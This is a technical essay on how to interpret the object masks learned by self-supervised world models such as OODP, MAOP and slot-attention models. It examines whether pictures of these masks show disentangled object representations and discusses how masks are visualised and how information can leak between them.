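# Inspecting learned object masks to judge whether a self-supervised world model represents objects separately

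## World models, object masks and what separate representations would mean

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change, usually given the action an agent takes. Some world models that learn from video also divide each frame into object masks, each marking the pixels that belong to one object. Researchers often display these masks as images, one object per panel, and treat them as evidence of how the model represents the scene internally.

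Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019) drew this inference about MAOP, a model they trained on simple video games, in *Object-Oriented Dynamics Learning through Multi-Level Abstraction*. Their figure shows masks picking out the player's character, a monster, fires, ladders and walls in game levels that were new to the model. They wrote that this "demonstrates that model can learn disentangled object representations". Researchers use "disentangled" to mean, roughly, that the model keeps its information about each object separate from its information about the others.

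Researchers also draw conclusions from missing masks. In *Linking vision and motion for self-supervised object-centric perception*, Stocking, Murez and colleagues (2023) trained a model on street video from cars. If no mask follows a particular vehicle, they argue, this "indicates that the model is not disentangling that object's features" from the rest of the scene. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) compared the masks of two image encoders on PushT, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block. From the pictures, they concluded that one encoder gave each object its own part of the representation, while the other broke objects into fragments and mixed them with the background.

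Whether a mask supports conclusions like these depends on what the mask does in the model and what the authors mean by "separate".

### Learning by predicting

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds it applied to dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators, and defines it broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Zhu distinguishes passive models, which learn regularities by watching, from action-conditioned models, which predict how the environment responds to an agent's actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) treats action-conditioning as one of the properties that set a world model apart from a generic predictor, because an action-conditioned model can predict, for example, what would happen if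 the agent turned left instead of right. Most of the models discussed here are action-conditioned. The driving model, which reconstructs the frames it receives and forecasts the car's own path, is not, but its authors interpret its masks in the same way.

A scene from a platform game makes the idea concrete. There is a player, a monster that roams about, and some walls. The model receives the recent frames and actions, written $h_t$, together with the current action $a_t$, and estimates the next frame $o_{t+1}$:

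$$p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

If the action is "right", a good prediction shows the player a little further right, or in the same place if a wall is in the way. The monster should continue on its course whatever the action. Predicting all this is much easier for a model that has some record of where the player, the monster and the walls are, but nobody gives the model one.

Training is self-supervised, so the learning signal comes from the data and not from human labels. In the simplest case, the model predicts the next frame, and training adjusts the model to reduce the difference between its prediction and the actual frame. This saves the cost of annotation but leaves open what the model will treat as an object. Stocking and colleagues ask whether a person riding a bicycle should count as one object or two, and answer that it depends on what the information is for. A labeller has to choose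 in advance, while a self-supervised model's grouping depends on its training objective and need not match anyone's labels.

### The object mask

An object mask gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1 for belonging to one object, or to one class of objects such as all the walls. Zhu, Huang and Zhang (2018), in *Object-Oriented Dynamics Predictor*, compute the weights in a way that has become typical. Their model, OODP, is a forerunner of MAOP. For every pixel $(u,v)$ a neural network produces one score $f(u,v,c)$ for each mask channel $c$. A softmax then turns the scores at that pixel into weights:

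$$M_c(u,v) = \frac{e^{f(u,v,c)}}{\sum_{i} e^{f(u,v,i)}}$$

Suppose the game model has three channels, one each for the player, the monster and everything static. If the scores at a pixel on the monster's body are 1, 4 and 0, the weights are 0.047, 0.936 and 0.017, so the pixel is assigned almost entirely to the monster's channel.

The weights at each pixel always add up to one, so a channel can gain weight only if another loses it. The formula therefore divides up the frame whatever the channels have learned, and even an untrained network with random scores would produce a division, though not a sensible one. If the masks line up with objects, the network has learned to do that, but their low overlap is partly due to the formula.

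The same arithmetic makes the channels depend on each other. If the static channel covers the walls and the empty space, it has a player-shaped hole wherever the player stands, and anyone could work out the player's position from that channel alone. So even in a flawless set of masks, some channels carry information about more than one thing.

### Slots

Many newer models store objects in slots, a fixed number of vectors that are each meant to hold one object. For the game scene, a model might have three or four slots, each a list of perhaps a hundred numbers. These models usually fill their slots using Slot Attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020).

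An encoder first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, one for each location. In the original version the slots $s_1, \dots, s_K$ start as random draws from a common distribution, so that any slot can end up with any object. The module then compares every location with every slot. It passes features and slots through learned linear maps $k$ and $q$ into a shared space of dimension $D$, takes their dot product, and applies a softmax:

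$$A_{i,j} = \frac{e^{m_{i,j}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{m_{i,l}}}, \qquad m_{i,j} = \frac{k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j)}{\sqrt{D}}$$

Here $i$ is a location and $j$ a slot. The sum in the denominator runs over the slots, so the weights at each location add up to one across all slots. Features on the monster that go to slot 2 are therefore largely unavailable to slot 1. This is all that the literature means when it describes slots as competing for parts of the image. In more ordinary forms of attention, the sum runs only over the locations, so every slot could put its full weight on the monster without reducing the weight available to the others.

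Each slot then takes an average of the features, weighted by its share of each location, and a small recurrent network uses that average to update the slot. The module repeats the comparison and the update, three times in Locatello and colleagues' experiments. They found that after the first round a slot's map could still cover parts of several objects, and that by the second round slots had begun to specialise. The procedure resembles soft k-means clustering, with slots as the cluster centres. In their unsupervised experiments, they trained the module by having a decoder reconstruct the image from the slots alone.

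Adding a network that predicts the next slots from the current slots and an action turns this into a world model. *GOLeWM* (Donninelli and Panizon, 2026) does this without reconstruction. For PushT, its encoder fills four slots of 128 numbers each, and its predictor is trained to match the slots that the encoder extracts from the next frame. Coloured overlays in the paper show where each slot attended.

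### Three kinds of mask

Pictures of masks from OODP, from GOLeWM and from Locatello and colleagues' decoder look much alike on the page. They show different things.

OODP uses detector masks, which a detector network produces from the image and passes to the part of the model that predicts motion. The OODP paper describes the masks as a bottleneck that lets only object-level information through. In the game scene, the wall's mask is the motion network's only source of information about the wall next to the player. Blanking out that mask would make the network predict that the player walks straight on.

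An attention mask is the map $A_{i,j}$ for one slot, laid out as an image. It shows where the slot drew its information from during encoding, but not what that information was, because the slot stores a weighted average of feature vectors and the mask contains only the weights.

A decoder mask, or alpha mask, arises at the other end of the model. In Locatello and colleagues' design the decoder draws each slot separately, producing a colour image $\hat{x}_k$ and a mask $\alpha_k$. After a softmax across the slots, the masks serve as mixing weights for the final picture:

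$$\hat{x}(u,v) = \sum_{k} \alpha_k(u,v)\,\hat{x}_k(u,v)$$

The mask shows which pixels the decoder assigns to a slot when it reconstructs the scene. A model such as GOLeWM doesn't reconstruct the scene, so it has no decoder masks.

One model can have both an attention mask and a decoder mask for the same slot, and the two can differ. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) reports that attention weights often settle on small regions inside an object, while the decoder's alpha masks come closer to its full outline. In *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022) compared both kinds of mask from the same model with human segmentations of everyday photographs. The average overlap was 12.0 per cent for the attention masks and 13.9 per cent for the decoder masks. Their decoder was a transformer, which itself uses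 attention, so its masks came from how it attended to the slots and not from mixing weights. *MUFASA* (Bock, Schüßler and colleagues, 2026) also notes that each image patch can be assigned to its strongest slot using either the attention maps or the decoder's maps. Readers therefore can't tell which kind of mask a figure shows if it is labelled only "learned masks".

Of the three masks, only the detector mask is the representation that the model uses to predict. In a slot-based world model, the predictor works on the slot vectors. Once those vectors exist, deleting the attention masks and the decoder with its masks would not change the predicted slots. Both kinds of mask are evidence about the vectors, since attention masks come from the process that produces the vectors and decoder masks come from a process that reads them.

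*Slot-JEPA* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is one exception to this division. It holds the content of the slots fixed over a stretch of video and predicts how their spatial masks will move, whereas object-centric predictors, by the paper's account, commonly update the whole content of every slot at each step. The paper also cautions readers about interpreting the masks, calling the slots "object-centric components rather than guaranteed physical-instance segmentations".

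### Three claims about separation

The phrase "disentangled object representations" can stand for three claims, and papers do not always say which one they intend.

One thing "separate representations" could mean is that the model divides the pixels by object, so that the player's pixels fall in one mask and the monster's in another. A good picture of the masks can establish this directly, and a large sample of pictures is better.

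Another is that the content of each slot concerns one object. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, give this claim a precise form, while noting that no definition of an object commands universal agreement. They suppose that each scene arises from true vectors $z_1, \dots, z_K$, one per object, listing properties such as position and colour. The model succeeds if every object $k$ has its own inferred slot $\hat{z}_j$ such that, in all scenes,

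$$\hat{z}_j = h_k(z_k)$$

for some smooth, invertible function $h_k$. Applied to the game, the player's slot must depend on the player's properties alone. If the monster moves and the player does not, the player's slot must stay exactly as it was. Because $h_k$ is invertible, the slot must also retain everything about the player that the true vector contains. Object-level disentanglement is the usual name for this separation of content, and leakage is the name for its failure, when the slot assigned to one object stores information about another.

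The remaining claim is that colour, position and shape occupy separate dimensions within a slot. Brady and colleagues' definition does not require this, since $h_k$ may mix an object's properties across every number in the slot. Singh, Kim and Ahn (2022), in *Neural Systematic Binder*, call the ordinary slot "an entangled vector" for this reason, and build slots out of blocks that each learn one property. *Slot-VAE* (2023) distinguishes object-level from attribute-level disentanglement, and notes that the original Slot Attention shows no obvious sign of the latter. An object mask cannot test this claim, because it does not show how properties are arranged within the slot's vector.

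In slot models, a mask that fits one object doesn't guarantee that the slot represents only that object. The encoder computes the feature vector at a location on the player's body from a surrounding patch of the image, or in some encoders from the whole image. A slot that averages features strictly within the player's outline can therefore still encode the monster's position. Donninelli and Panizon report a case of this kind in GOLeWM, where a slot focused on the pusher also carried information about the block's position. Conversely, a slot that attends to a small patch in the middle of the monster could encode the monster's position and nothing about anything else, even though its mask would look like a poor outline.

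### What moves, and why

Zhu, Wang and colleagues concluded that MAOP both separated objects and distinguished them by how they behave. They sorted the contents of their games into three kinds. A controllable object, like the player, is one whose motion depends directly on the agent's action. An uncontrollable dynamic object, like the monster, moves, but not because of that action. A static object does not move but may strongly affect objects that do, which is why their figure includes walls, ladders and even free space. The player stops at a wall, climbs a ladder and falls through empty space.

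A single frame does not show which objects can move or which one the button presses control. The player and the monster are both small figures on a platform, and a monster that is standing still could be part of the scenery. A mask drawn on one frame can show that the model separated the monster from the wall, but not that it represents the monster as mobile and the wall as fixed. A second frame helps show what moves, but it does not settle which figure is being controlled, because the player and the monster may both have moved right just after someone pressed "right".

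More video is not always enough either. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes how a model can learn to ignore actions when all its training data come from an agent with narrow habits. If the recordings show an expert who always jumps when fire approaches, the fire alone predicts the jump, and the model can fit the recordings well without using the action it receives. In effect, it learns the average outcome of the possible actions, weighted by how often the expert takes each one in that situation. When the expert nearly always jumps, the model predicts roughly the outcome of a jump, whatever action it receives.

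Such a model could mask the player perfectly in every frame and still predict a jump when the given action is a step left. To test whether it treats the player as controllable, one has to start from the same state, change the action, and check whether the prediction for the player changes too.

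## Two models that learned masks by predicting frames

Guangxiang Zhu and colleagues at Tsinghua University built OODP and MAOP. By 2018, neural networks could already predict the next frame of a video game from the current frame and the player's action, but they modelled the motion of pixels and did badly when the layout of a level changed. Zhu and colleagues wanted a model that could learn from a few levels how a wall affects a player, and still predict the effect correctly when the walls were in different places. OODP, their first attempt, converts each frame into object masks and predicts all motion from the masks. MAOP followed in 2019 and was designed for scenes in which several objects move at once. In the MAOP paper, the group cited pictures of masks as evidence that the model had learned disentangled representations.

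### From a frame to masks

OODP takes one frame and one action and predicts the next frame. It assumes that earlier frames don't matter and that the game involves no chance. An object detector produces the masks, a dynamics network predicts how far each moving object will travel, and a background extractor supplies everything that doesn't move.

The detector has one convolutional network per mask. The networks have the same architecture but separate weights, and a softmax across their outputs divides each pixel among the masks. Zhu and colleagues set the number of "dynamic" and "static" masks in advance. A dynamic mask is for a single object, because two moving objects may move differently. A static mask is for a whole class, such as all the walls in the level, because every wall has the same effect on the player.

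The softmax alone would tolerate a pixel that belongs one third to the player, one third to the walls and one third to the ladders. To discourage this, training includes an entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}} = -\sum_{u,v}\sum_{c} M_c(u,v)\,\log M_c(u,v)$$

A pixel that belongs wholly to one mask adds nothing to this loss. A pixel shared equally among three masks adds 1.10, and one with shares of 0.047, 0.936 and 0.017 adds about 0.28. Training therefore favours masks that assign each pixel almost entirely to one mask, whether or not the assignment is correct. OODP's masks are crisp partly because of this loss, so their crispness is weak evidence that the detector has found the right object.

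### From masks to the next frame

To predict where the player will go, OODP needs to know where the player is. It uses the centre of mass of the player's mask, which Zhu and colleagues call the expected location:

$$\bar u_j = \frac{\sum_{u,v} u\,M_j(u,v)}{\sum_{u,v} M_j(u,v)}, \qquad \bar v_j = \frac{\sum_{u,v} v\,M_j(u,v)}{\sum_{u,v} M_j(u,v)}$$

The model cuts a square window around that point from each of the other masks. The window is 33 pixels wide in frames of 80 by 80 pixels, on the principle that objects mostly affect their neighbours. Zhu and colleagues blocked the training signal from flowing back through the window's position, so that training would change the mask contents inside the window but not the window's position.

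A separate small network then handles each pairing of a moving object with another mask. In a level with a player, walls and ladders, one network learns what walls do to the player and another learns what ladders do. Each receives the cropped mask, together with maps of the pixel coordinates, and outputs an effect $E(O_i, D_j)$, which is a horizontal and a vertical push for every possible action. The model adds up the effects and selects the ones for the action the player took:

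$$V_j = \Big(\sum_{i \neq j} E(O_i, D_j) + E_{\text{self}}(D_j)\Big)\cdot a$$

Here $a$ has a 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others, and $E_{\text{self}}$ is the object's default motion. Suppose the player's default motion for "right" is two pixels to the right. If a wall is directly in the way, the wall network can contribute two pixels to the left, making the motion vector $V_j$ zero.

The player's mask only determines where the window goes and isn't an input to these networks. Everything else the prediction takes from the frame has to come through the other masks.

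The last step draws the next frame. A spatial transformer, a module that shifts an image by interpolating between pixels, moves each dynamic object's pixels by its motion vector. The background extractor supplies the rest. It is an encoder and decoder that compress the frame to 128 numbers and rebuild from them a picture $I_{\text{bg}}$ of whatever doesn't change. Writing $T_j$ for a shift by $V_j$, the prediction is

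$$\hat I^{(t+1)} = \sum_j T_j\big(M_j^{(t)} I^{(t)}\big) + \Big(1 - \sum_j T_j\big(M_j^{(t)}\big)\Big) I_{\text{bg}}^{(t)}$$

where $j$ runs over the dynamic masks only. The model cuts out the player, pastes the cut-out in its new place and fills the remainder with background.

### What the training rewards

Zhu and colleagues trained OODP with and without an extra loss that uses a rough map of where things are moving. In the table, $p_j$ is the expected location $(\bar u_j, \bar v_j)$.

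| Loss | Formula | Weight without motion map | Weight with motion map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | $\lVert \hat I^{(t+1)} - I^{(t+1)} \rVert^2$ | 100 | 10 |
| Highway | $\sum_j \lVert p_j^{(t)} + V_j^{(t)} - p_j^{(t+1)} \rVert^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy | as above | 0.1 | 1 |
| Reconstruction | $\lVert \sum_j M_j^{(t)} I^{(t)} + (1 - \sum_j M_j^{(t)}) I_{\text{bg}}^{(t)} - I^{(t)} \rVert^2$ | 100 | not used |
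| Consistency | $\sum_j \lVert M_j^{(t+1)} - T_j(M_j^{(t)}) \rVert^2$ | 1 | not used |
| Background | $\lVert I_{\text{bg}}^{(t+1)} - I_{\text{bg}}^{(t)} \rVert^2$ | 1 | not used |
| Proposal | $\lVert \sum_j M_j^{(t)} - M_{\text{proposal}}^{(t)} \rVert^2$ | not used | 1 |

The prediction loss compares the predicted frame with the real one. The highway loss adds the predicted motion to the player's old location and compares the result with the location of the player's mask in the next frame. This gives the masks and motion vectors some feedback before the model has learned to generate frames. The reconstruction loss compares the current frame with a version rebuilt from the dynamic masks and the background, the consistency loss compares a shifted mask with the mask that the detector finds a moment later, and the background loss penalizes changes in the background picture.

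None of these formulas contains a label for the player or the walls, but they can still lead to masks shaped like objects. The background cannot change, so any pixels that move have to go into a dynamic mask. Each dynamic mask moves as a block, so if one held both the player and a monster, the model would have to shift them by the same amount and would draw one of them in the wrong place whenever they moved differently. Training therefore separates things that move differently, but two figures that always moved together could share a mask without increasing the training loss.

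The formulas for prediction and reconstruction contain only the dynamic masks and the background picture, so a wall's static mask never helps to draw the wall. Apart from the softmax and the entropy loss, only its usefulness in predicting how the player will move shapes it. If OODP puts walls in one static mask and ladders in another, it is presumably because walls block the player and ladders can be climbed.

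The same formulas also allow imprecise outlines. If the player's mask includes a margin of plain black background, the model moves that margin along with the player and pastes it onto more black, so the predicted frame is still perfect. Reconstruction doesn't penalise the margin either, because the frame and the background picture match there. An untidy outline on a plain background therefore doesn't show, on its own, that OODP failed to separate the player from the scenery.

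### OODP in new levels

Zhu and colleagues tested OODP on *Monster Kong*, a platform game with walls that block the player and ladders to climb. An agent pressing random buttons collected the training frames. They trained on one to five levels, then tested predictions in ten levels with new layouts. They measured zero-error accuracy, the share of frames in which the player's predicted location was exactly right. They compared OODP with two earlier predictors that also take actions as input, the AC Model, which predicts whole frames, and CDNA, which predicts the motion of pixels.

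| Zero-error accuracy in unseen levels | 1 training level | 3 training levels | 5 training levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OODP without motion map | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| OODP with motion map | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| AC Model | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| CDNA | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The AC Model scored 0.99 in the levels it had trained on, regardless of how many there were. A model can evidently predict familiar levels almost perfectly without learning anything about walls that applies to new ones, so only the results on unseen levels can show whether OODP learned about objects. On unseen levels, OODP had a large lead with three or more training levels. With only one, CDNA scored 0.33, marginally better than either version of OODP, although OODP scored higher when errors of under a pixel counted as correct.

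Motion prediction also improved with more training levels. For the version without the motion map, Zhu and colleagues report a root-mean-square error of 1.09 pixels in unseen levels after training on one level and 0.29 pixels after training on five.

They also changed how some objects looked. One set of test levels, S0, differed from training only in layout, and six more, S1 to S6, differed in both layout and appearance. Accuracy was 0.94 on S0 and between 0.88 and 0.94 on the others, while the motion error rose from 0.29 to at most 0.40 pixels. The detector had evidently not just memorised exact pixel patterns. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to convolutional networks' ability to learn the essential patterns in an object's appearance. The result would also be expected if the detector's training depended on how objects behave as well as how they look. The test can't distinguish these explanations,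 because the altered objects still resembled the originals to some degree.

A further test used photographs of Mars, with a simulated rover that explores the terrain and gets stuck on slopes of five degrees or more. After training on five landscapes, OODP predicted the rover's exact position in 70 per cent of frames from ten new landscapes, compared with 46 per cent for CDNA and 10 per cent for the AC Model. OODP and the AC Model did worse than they had after training on five levels of the game, while CDNA did better.

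The NeurIPS reviewers of Zhu and colleagues' paper disagreed about how much the work had achieved. One praised an architecture that "verifiably develops an object-oriented representation from raw perception". Another objected that the experiments covered only one game and that the assumption of a static background was too strong for realistic scenes such as driving. A third noted that the scenes had at most two objects, that the total loss had six parts, and that nobody had used the model to choose actions.

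### MAOP's three levels

MAOP addressed several of these objections. Zhu and colleagues argued that existing object-based methods had structural limitations and were hard to train on scenes with several moving objects. They divided the learning into three levels to make it easier.

The first level, motion detection, compares frames and marks the regions where something appears to be moving, without working out how many objects there are. At the second level, instance segmentation, a network learns to split those regions into individual objects, so that two monsters passing each other don't count as one large moving patch. The results serve as proposals for the third level, dynamics learning. As in OODP, a detector produces masks, a dynamics network predicts motion from the action and the relations between objects, and the model assembles the next frame. The proposals guide the dynamic masks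 towards the individual moving objects found at the second level. All three levels learn without human labels.

In the main comparison on *Monster Kong*, Zhu and colleagues trained the models on three levels and tested them on five unseen ones. MAOP predicted the player's exact location 99 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for CDNA and 26 per cent for OODP.

These figures reverse the earlier paper's ranking of the two older models. With three training levels, OODP had scored 0.73 or 0.86 there and CDNA 0.20. The tests were not the same, and if the newer one had more moving objects, that would help to explain OODP's lower score, but not why CDNA did so much better than before. Neither model's score should be treated as a fixed property of its architecture. CDNA also produces masks, but according to the OODP paper they don't respond to static objects such as walls and ladders.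 If that was still true in the later test, CDNA predicted the player's exact location in four frames out of five without usable wall masks, so high accuracy doesn't by itself imply that a model has separated out the walls.

Zhu and colleagues also tested MAOP on *Flappy Bird*, *Freeway* and six Atari games, and used it for planning with tree search. Tree search tries out many sequences of actions in a simulator and picks the most promising. With MAOP as the simulator, the search earned a reward of 38.19 over 21 runs in unseen levels, compared with 38.41 when the simulator was the real game. This small difference is good evidence that MAOP's predictions stay accurate over several steps, but accurate predictions would help a planner however the model produced them.

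### The masked figures and the conclusion

Zhu and colleagues made the mask figures in both papers in much the same way. They ran the detector on frames from unseen levels, binarised each mask so that every pixel was either in or out, and multiplied the mask by the frame. The resulting panel shows the original game artwork where the mask is on and nothing elsewhere. For MAOP, they displayed only the masks they considered informative.

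In the OODP figure, the dynamic masks show the moving characters, and the static masks show ladders, walls and free space. Zhu and colleagues concede that the masks are "not as fine as those derived from the supervised image segmentation". They still conclude that each mask contains one class of objects, and that the model has learned to connect how a class looks with how it affects motion.

The MAOP figure covers three games. The masks isolate the characters and scenery in *Monster Kong*, the bird and pipes in *Flappy Bird*, and the chicken and cars in *Freeway*. The pipes count as moving objects only because the view scrolls past them, so "dynamic" here means moving across the screen, not through the game's world.

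Zhu and colleagues concluded from these pictures that MAOP's object representations are disentangled. The masks do not mark which moving object the player controls. MAOP identifies that object with a separate procedure that uses the learned dynamics.

A test in the OODP paper helps explain the decision to show only informative masks. The designers have to choose a maximum number of masks without knowing how many kinds of object a game contains, so Zhu and colleagues trained OODP with a maximum of three masks and again with a maximum of five. Accuracy hardly changed, at 0.840 and 0.842. With five, however, two masks detected walls and another two detected ladders. The group ran a similar test on MAOP with three, five and eight masks.

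Zhu and colleagues present the duplicates as harmless redundancy, which is true for prediction. The model sums the effects of all the masks, so it makes no difference whether one network predicts the whole effect of a wall or two networks predict half each. The duplicates are more of a problem for the claim about disentanglement, because they show that OODP's training doesn't guarantee one mask per class and that prediction accuracy won't reveal when this fails. Each panel of the five-mask figure would look fine by itself, since it shows only walls or only ladders, so a reader has to see all the masks to rule out duplication.

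### What was supplied and what was learned

The separation of moving and static things in the figures is partly built into the architecture rather than learned. The spatial transformer can move the contents of a dynamic mask, while the contents of a static mask can't move. These two categories, and the number of masks in each, were fixed before training. The model still had to learn which pixels to put in which mask, and it could have failed at that, for instance by leaving the monster in the background and drawing it in the wrong place in every frame.

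The proposals supplied more guidance. In the version of OODP that uses them, the proposal loss compares the sum of the dynamic masks with a map of moving regions, produced by a simple foreground detector that Zhu and colleagues took from earlier work. The map shows which area the dynamic masks should cover together, but not how to divide it among them. The version without proposals was more accurate in unseen levels, at 0.95 against 0.82 after five training levels, so OODP could learn to predict well without this map. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the proposals sometimes introduced noise, but recommend them because they make training more stable. Zhu and colleagues don't say which version produced the masks in the figure.

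MAOP relies more heavily on outside guidance. Its proposals come from a network that has already split the moving regions into individual objects, so when the player and the monster appear in different masks, this is due in large part to the lower levels. The training is still self-supervised, but this weakens the idea that the separation emerged from predicting frames. A clean division between moving objects in MAOP's figure is therefore less surprising than it would be in a model that learned only from prediction error.

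The separation of walls from ladders is more impressive, because neither belongs to a moving region and so motion proposals cannot pick them out. OODP's designers supplied two or more empty static masks and separate networks to read them, but the image losses don't involve these masks. The model most plausibly learned to tell walls from ladders by their effects on the player. Walls and ladders also look different, but a division by colour and texture is less likely because no loss rewards the detector for describing them, and a division that ignored how things affect the player would be of no use to the dynamics network.

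### Masks as the only route to the prediction

The best argument for Zhu and colleagues' inference is that OODP's dynamics network receives information about the frame only through the masks. If the model correctly predicts that the player will stop at a wall in a level it has never seen, information about the wall must have reached the dynamics network through a mask. The accuracy of 0.95 in unseen levels is therefore evidence about the masks, which it would not be if the network could bypass them.

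This argument establishes that the masks together contain the information needed for the prediction, but not which mask contains it. Because the motion vector is a sum over masks, information about the wall could come from the wall's channel, the ladders' channel or both without changing the total. The pictures are supposed to resolve this by showing that the wall's channel contains only walls.

But the pictures show binarised masks, while the dynamics network receives the soft ones. Suppose the weights on a stretch of wall are 0.98 when a nearby monster faces left and 0.93 when it faces right. Binarising turns both into 1, so the panels look identical. The dynamics network still gets the original weights and could use them to predict what the monster will do next. A mask that appears to cover only wall would then also carry information about the monster. This is an inference from the architecture.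 Zhu and colleagues did not test for such an effect or report one.

Researchers have also observed the effect in concept bottleneck models, which predict a set of human-labelled concepts from the input and then base their answer on those concepts alone, much as OODP bases its predictions on masks. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues trained such models on a toy problem with two yes-or-no concepts, where the right answer was "yes" if at least one concept was present. When the concepts were soft values and training put little weight on predicting them correctly, the value for the first concept strongly predicted both the second concept and the answer. Learning the concepts separately and rounding them to 0 or 1 before using them blocked the extra information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026)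 uses the term "inter-concept leakage" for a concept's representation containing more information about another concept than the true labels would provide.

Unlike these models, OODP has no labels to hold a mask to its intended meaning, which leaves more room for leakage. But its entropy loss pushes the mask weights towards 0 and 1, which leaves less room for gradations. Going by the layer sizes that Zhu and colleagues list, each output of a mask network also depends on only a patch of the frame about 25 pixels across, so a wall's mask could pick up something about a monster beside it but not about one on the far side of the level.

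Soft weights also affect position. If a player covers 64 pixels centred on row 20 of an 80 by 80 frame, with a mask weight of 1 on each, then adding a weight of just 0.001 to each of the other 6,336 pixels pulls the expected location down to about row 22. Binarising the mask would hide these extra weights. In practice training would tend to remove them. They would also make the player's expected location move less than the player does, which would set the highway loss at odds with the prediction loss. The example shows only that a binarised mask can look perfect while the expected location is off by more than the model's typical error.

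A simple experiment would address much of this by binarising the masks before they reach the dynamics network and measuring how much accuracy falls. If accuracy stayed near 0.95, the displayed masks would contain nearly all the information needed for prediction. Zhu and colleagues binarised the masks only for display.

*MOSH-WM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) moves towards this kind of restriction. It also computes each object's position from its mask, but first assigns every pixel to the slot with the largest weight there and sets the other slots' weights to zero. This would eliminate the haze in the example above, but not gradations, because that slot keeps its soft weight. The masks come from a pretrained, frozen slot encoder, and the model learns from passive video, with no actions.

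Wang and colleagues keep appearance out of the position estimate because they think ordinary slots mix geometry with appearance and identity. A separate pathway carries the appearance needed to draw the next frame. Removing the part of the model that works on mask-derived positions nearly doubled the perceptual error of its predictions over 30 frames, from 0.086 to 0.167, so the masks contribute a good deal to the forecasts. But the forecasts don't depend on the masks alone, because the network that updates the positions also receives a summary of past slots, including their appearance. Accurate motion in MOSH-WM is therefore weaker evidence about the content of its masks than accurate motion in OODP.

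## What pictures of masks show and what they hide

A mask is an array of numbers, so anyone who makes a picture of one has to choose how to turn the numbers into colours. Zhu and colleagues binarised the masks for their figures, but there are other ways to display them.

### From weights to colours

Consider a single pixel where the monster touches a wall. Suppose the network gives it scores, or logits, of 1.0 for the monster's mask, 0.9 for the wall's and 0.2 for the player's. The softmax turns these into weights:

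$$\frac{\left(e^{1.0},\; e^{0.9},\; e^{0.2}\right)}{e^{1.0}+e^{0.9}+e^{0.2}} \approx (0.42,\; 0.38,\; 0.19)$$

The model barely distinguishes monster from wall here. Whether a reader can see that depends on the type of picture.

| Type of picture | How the pixel looks | What the picture leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map, one panel per mask | Mid-grey in the monster's panel, slightly darker in the wall's | Differences between panels, if each has its own colour scale |
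| Threshold at 0.5 | Blank in every panel | How close each weight came to the threshold |
| Strongest mask | Solidly the monster's colour | The size of the lead and all the weaker masks |
| Weighted colour overlay | A faint tint over the original frame | Exact weights, which blend with the frame's own colours |
| Masked frame | The original pixel, dimmed, or black after thresholding | What the model has stored about the pixel's appearance |
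| Per-slot reconstruction | The colour that each slot's decoder produces there | The mask weights, if the reconstruction is unmasked |
| Track over time | Not visible, but it shifts the monster's average position a little | The shape of the mask |

A threshold of 0.5 assigns the pixel to no mask. The strongest-mask rule assigns it to the monster and gives it the same solid colour as a pixel with logits of 6, 1 and 0, where the monster's weight is 0.99. If the wall's logit rose from 0.9 to 1.1, no weight would change by more than 0.05, but the pixel would switch to the wall's colour. More masks make the problem worse. With the 21 slots in Stocking and colleagues' driving model, the largest weight at a pixel can be slightly under 5 per cent.

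Some information is lost before the masks are coloured. Many models compute one weight per image patch, so all 256 pixels in a patch 16 pixels wide share a weight, and any smooth contour in an enlarged picture comes from interpolation. Transformer decoders also have several attention heads that run in parallel, each producing its own map. Bock and colleagues average the heads before assigning each patch to its strongest slot. If one head attended to the player and another to the monster, the average would cover both, and the picture would look the same as if every head had attended to both.

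Masked frames are easy to misread because their detail comes from the original frame. A panel can show the monster's teeth even if the model has stored only that something purple is there. Critics of saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output, have raised a similar concern.

Per-slot reconstructions are better in this respect, since the decoder has to draw them from the slot, but it helps to see them without their masks. *Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations in the Presence of Complex Textures* (Papa, Winther and Dittadi, 2022) examines MONet, a model in which one network segments the image and another learns a vector for each segment. MONet's reconstructions showed fragments of objects when the masks were applied, but mostly plain colours with little relation to objects when the masks were removed. MONet takes the shapes in its final image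 from the segmentation network, so a sharp outline in a masked reconstruction doesn't show that the vector contains the object's shape.

Tracks show whether a mask stays with the same object, which a single frame cannot show. Stocking and colleagues found that many of their masks followed the same vehicle or pedestrian over time and from one camera to another, even when the masks fitted the objects poorly. They measured tracking by reducing each mask to its weighted centre. This works when a mask covers one object, but if it covers a car on each side of the road, its centre is on the empty tarmac between them.

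### Attention masks and decoder masks of one model

*Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* describes DeepObjectLog, a model that learns to find digits or playing cards when its only label describes the whole image, such as the sum of the digits. Its attention masks cover much less of each object than its decoder masks do, so a reader who saw only the attention masks might conclude that the model had missed most of each card.

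*Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a slot can represent a whole object while attending to only a small part of it. The paper introduces MESH, the variant of Slot Attention that DeepObjectLog uses, which pushes attention weights towards 0 and 1. On images of simple overlapping shapes, each MESH slot attended to a small part of one shape, yet the decoder reconstructed the whole shape. The image encoder had already carried information from the shape's edges to its centre, so the slot could collect it there. The small regions are partly due to MESH's design, because ordinary Slot Attention usually attends to the whole object.

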